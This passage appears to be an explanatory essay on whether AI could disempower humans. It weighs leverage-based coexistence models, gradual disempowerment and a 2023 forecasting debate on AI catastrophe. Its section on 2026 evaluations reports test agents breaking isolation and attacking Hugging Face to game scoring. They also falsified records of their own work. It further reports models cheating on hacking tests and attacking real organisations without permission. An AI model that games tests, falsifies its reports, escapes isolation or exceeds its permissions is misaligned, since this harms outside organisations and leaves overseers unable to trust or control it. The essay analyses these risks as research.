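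Species can coexist for reasons other than fear. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the wolves catch more rodents there. People ignore most species in the sea. An optimist can add that greater capability makes avoidance and trade easier, as well as violence. A superintelligence that wanted energy might build its own supply instead of fighting over ours, and people could do work for it that ants can't do for us, because people can understand instructions. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously but accepts that AGI should not be expected to attempt one if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

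### When the weaker side has nothing to offer or threaten

Mohseni's reply is that peaceful coexistence is good for the weaker side only while it has leverage, either because the stronger side needs something from it or because it can make conflict expensive. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people can leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

*share of resources people need < AI's dependence on people + cost people can impose on it*

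Dependence here is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help. The cost people can impose is a fraction of the AI's maximum output. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 10 percent of its output without them, they would also need to be able to destroy more than another 10 percent by fighting. Even when the condition holds, a hard bargainer might give people less than they had before, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if the talks failed.

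The AI's capability does not appear in this formula. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, and the damage people can do will shrink relative to what the AI can produce. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from intelligence alone. An extremely capable AI might still have to treat people well if it relied on them to run its power stations, while a much less capable AI that didn't need people might not.

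Two examples offer some support for Mohseni's view that usefulness protects the weaker side only while it lasts. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Nearly all complex cells still have them, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

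Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, although they had no leverage over people who wanted their forest. They are useful because tourists pay a lot to see them, but many people also want them to survive for their own sake. Mohseni allows for a similar outcome with AI. He argues that once people have no leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them enough, and he uses "alignment" to mean how much it cares.

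Mohseni accepts one major exception. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, people would lose nothing, even if it neither needed nor cared about them. This seems possible for an AI with modest goals, but one whose goals could use unlimited resources would eventually compete with people for land, energy and materials.

Laws might protect people too, as they protect pensioners who no longer work. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from their property if they and AI systems accepted the same laws. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce those laws after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI to treat them well. Judges and police officers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, but it is unclear who would have a similar reason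 to protect humanity.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. The economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Because companies need labour, most people have money to spend, which leads companies to produce what people want.

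If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, this connection would weaken. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change would have to accept it. More of the economy might then serve AI systems and their operators. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

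Governments could change for similar reasons. A government that taxes workers has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens.

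Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them usually disappeared with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas going by passing them to one another.

A healthy part of society may not correct the others. For instance, if governments taxed AI and gave everyone an income, this could solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because people would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on their taxes.

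Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can substitute well enough for human work and that anyone who refuses to use it will lose out to competitors. Their argument doesn't require a superintelligence, a plot or a comparison with animals, though they do compare people in such an economy to cattle on a factory farm as an illustration. In the terms used earlier, people delegate one decision at a time and discover too late that they can't take the decisions back.

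Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do under pressure. It includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and people lose their influence without seriously resisting. Drawing on a history of warfare, he argues that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them. He expects strikes, political movements and perhaps major conflict, some of it before advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

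People are unlikely to stay passive, which makes a smooth decline in human control hard to believe, but it is less clear that they would win. Workers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gained shorter hours and, in many countries, the vote, partly by striking, and strikes worked because employers needed their labour. Resistance would therefore be strongest while the economy still relied on human labour, and it might come too late if most people noticed the problem only after losing their jobs.

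Others doubt that AI systems would end up with the power. If the systems do what their owners want, a few people would more likely control them and everyone else would lose influence. The owners could also ask their systems whether they were losing control and act on the answer. But a leader who learned that slowing down was wise might still refuse, for fear that a rival would go faster. For most people, it might make little difference whether a few owners or the AI systems had taken over.

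Gradual disempowerment has one advantage over the gorilla comparison because there are dozens of oil states to study but only one dominant species. Not all of them support it. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy, though it was one long before then and still taxes its workers heavily. Even the richest oil states need people, many of them foreign workers, to build their roads and staff their hospitals, so nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it needs almost no one.

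## How forecasters use the comparison and what evidence about AI adds

The gorilla comparison can be frightening, but forecasters have to give a numerical probability of a bad outcome. In 2023, a group of them spent eight weeks arguing about AI, partly about which past cases to base that probability on.

Their project followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. Specialists took part alongside superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events over a year or two. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much.

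### The 2023 collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which the institute ran in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, many of whom they found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results don't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general.

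Participants debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

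The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the growing response of governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to take notice. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. That is only one person, but it is consistent with Freitas-Groff's finding that the animal record supports a high estimate only if one counts humans alone.

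The main question leaves out a situation like the gorillas', because billions of people living on at the mercy of AI would not count as a catastrophe under this definition. Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to the second species argument by asking when AI would become the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

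Only three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", so most of them expected something like the argument's conclusion to come true eventually, though some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The sceptics doubted that control would soon follow. They expected some important tasks to still require people, robots to lag behind software, and societies to hold back some powerful systems.

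### Two histories to start from

The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans got there. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to expect AI to kill everyone or to expect humans to survive alongside something smarter.

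Both starting points are weak in similar ways. Humans are the suspected cause of all the mammal extinctions, so the extinctions amount to one case. Humanity's long record of survival includes no years with a superintelligence, and if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be left to study the record.

A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake compared humans to cockroaches, asking who would go to the trouble of hunting down every last one. Blake is right that people rarely set out to exterminate a species. Mammoth hunters probably didn't either, yet mammoths died out, and humans have more in common with them than with cockroaches, which are small and breed fast.

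Other participants rejected base rates for AI altogether. A concerned participant called Pascal wrote that they would help little if AI made the economy grow by 15 percent a year. Another, Wesley, pointed out that different reference classes give different priors, which should at least make people doubt very confident ones. This applies equally to a prior of 0.1 percent and one of 99 percent.

Forecasters who give up base rates still need a starting point. Teshi, a member of the concerned group, noticed that sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humans to die out, while the concerned group listed what would have to go right for humans to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a probability of 70 percent, the chance that all five happen is about 17 percent. The sceptic therefore puts the risk of extinction at about 17 percent, while the concerned person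 puts the chance of survival at about 17 percent and the risk of extinction at about 83 percent.

Forecasters can't use arithmetic to choose between the lists. The choice depends on whether they see survival or extinction as the normal result when a more capable party arrives, and someone who is thinking of mammoths may decide this without noticing that they are relying on the animal record again.

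A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned group, because it is predicting a break with the past and nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Another reader agreed that this probably explains why the group relies on long theoretical arguments, but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader has a point, but the first reader's argument relies on a historical record that contains no superintelligence.

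### How much the starting point matters

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a starting estimate:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

A probability of 6 percent equals odds of 6 to 94. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds become 60 to 94, which is a probability of 60/154, or about 39 percent. The table applies the same evidence to three starting points, then adds a second, independent piece of evidence that is equally strong.

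| Starting estimate | A similar figure from the animal record | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Average primate | About 1% | About 9% |
| 6% | Average great ape | About 39% | About 86% |
| 50% | Humans only | About 91% | About 99% |

People who agree completely about the evidence can therefore still give very different probabilities. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs three independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach 50 percent, where the most worried person began. In the 2023 project, the final medians were 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned group, which differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. A single piece of evidence could bring the median sceptic up to the concerned group's median only if it were about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

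The middle column is only a comparison. The sceptics' initial median happened to match the figure for the average primate, but they did not base it on primates.

### Evidence they named in advance

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, most of them by 2030, and the groups made forecasts on the most promising ones. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the median concerned participant at 25 percent. Four of the events are listed below with the median answers.

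| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI writes and releases better AI software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
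| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question about the evaluator's finding narrowed the disagreement more than any other. To count, the finding would have to show that leading systems could devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and evade being switched off outside a test. The median sceptic's estimate would then rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. By Bayes' rule, this implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the finding, as in the example above.

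Some in the concerned group thought the finding would bring the danger closer, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time, and that governments would then act. If no such finding came by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to about 23 percent. Both groups thought it more likely than not that there would be no such finding by then, so most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned group growing less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected learning the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

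One rejected question was whether at least 40 percent of a panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would try to preserve themselves and gather resources. This question bears directly on the comparison with animals. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would have changed their estimate, whatever the panel's answer. These were ten-minute forecasts, so the result may be rough, but it suggests that the groups were not divided over a general claim about intelligence.

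### What evaluators had found by late 2026

Early in 2026, METR (formerly ARC Evals), the evaluator named in the forecasters' question, assessed the most capable agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a short summary of the results, these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which AI runs without its developer's permission, but the deployments could not have withstood significant security measures.

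A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

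The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated.

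METR's investigation was limited to three people spending six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

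Later in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during one of its routine tests of hacking ability. AISI has also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

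AISI's tests also show that AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder simulations. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run. The models had no human help, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, never beat that simulation.

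Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the developers' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

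Real systems were harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

### Ability, behaviour and lasting control

None of these results amounts to the finding the forecasters described. METR's July evidence comes closest, because agents evaded restrictions, gained access to another company's systems and tried to hide what they had done. But the evidence does not show that the agents could copy themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control, pay for computing power and keep running while people tried to stop them.

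A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James had pointed out that AI might only barely have all three abilities, and that such a finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. An evaluator could therefore answer yes while the systems were still easy to contain.

How much the July attack should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely it was in a future where people stay in control. Agents that cheat on tests seem likely whether or not people stay in control, given how often AISI sees cheating. A real attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was harder to expect. A likelihood ratio of 3 might be reasonable, though this is a guess. It would raise an estimated chance of people losing control from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, from 6 percent to 16 percent, or from 50 percent to 75 percent, depending on where the forecaster started.

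The number of agents should not increase the ratio much. The 700 attackers ran on a handful of models and read one another's messages, so they are no more independent than gorillas and tigers are as cases of human dominance. AISI's results aren't a fully separate case either, because the same company built the models.

We also learn little from the attack about whether AI could hold on to power. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR does not know why so many ended at about the same time. People then studied the records and published what they found. But the agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan to stay in control of anything, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

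Lasting control would require AI systems to keep prevailing after people had noticed and begun to respond. The campaign against the screwworm held it back for decades, but then the fly began to spread again, even though it couldn't plan. AISI's simulation had no defenders, so it didn't test whether AI systems could overcome a response. Tests of hacking also don't cover the slower way people could lose control, which is by handing over decisions one at a time without any system breaking a rule.

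Even with these gaps, such findings are better evidence about AI than the animal record. They concern actual machines and could have turned out differently. In July, most of the agents OpenAI launched might have given up on their impossible tasks, and another model might have failed AISI's hardest simulation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. By contrast, people knew that humans dominate gorillas before anyone used that fact as an argument.

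### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, five years earlier than the specialists' median forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'.

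Professional evaluators have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the longest tasks it can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

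The sceptics were closer to the truth about mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it only 10 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by September 2026. But the sceptics had said in advance that success in mathematics would hardly change their estimate of the danger, so they could consistently leave it almost unchanged now.

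Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, so it is too early to say which group predicted better overall. Accuracy on short-run questions may also be a poor guide to the long run. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the short-run questions from the 2022 tournament and found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

Faster progress matters for the sceptics' figures because much of their optimism was about timing. Besides extinction, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harms from AI such as the loss of half the human population or a collapse in well-being. The median sceptic gave a 7.6 percent chance of at least one of these outcomes before 2100 and a 30 percent chance within a thousand years. The concerned group's figures were 35 and 40 percent. If powerful AI is arriving decades earlier than the sceptics assumed, some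 of the risk they placed in later centuries belongs in this one, and they would have to raise their estimates for 2100 whatever they think of the comparison with gorillas.
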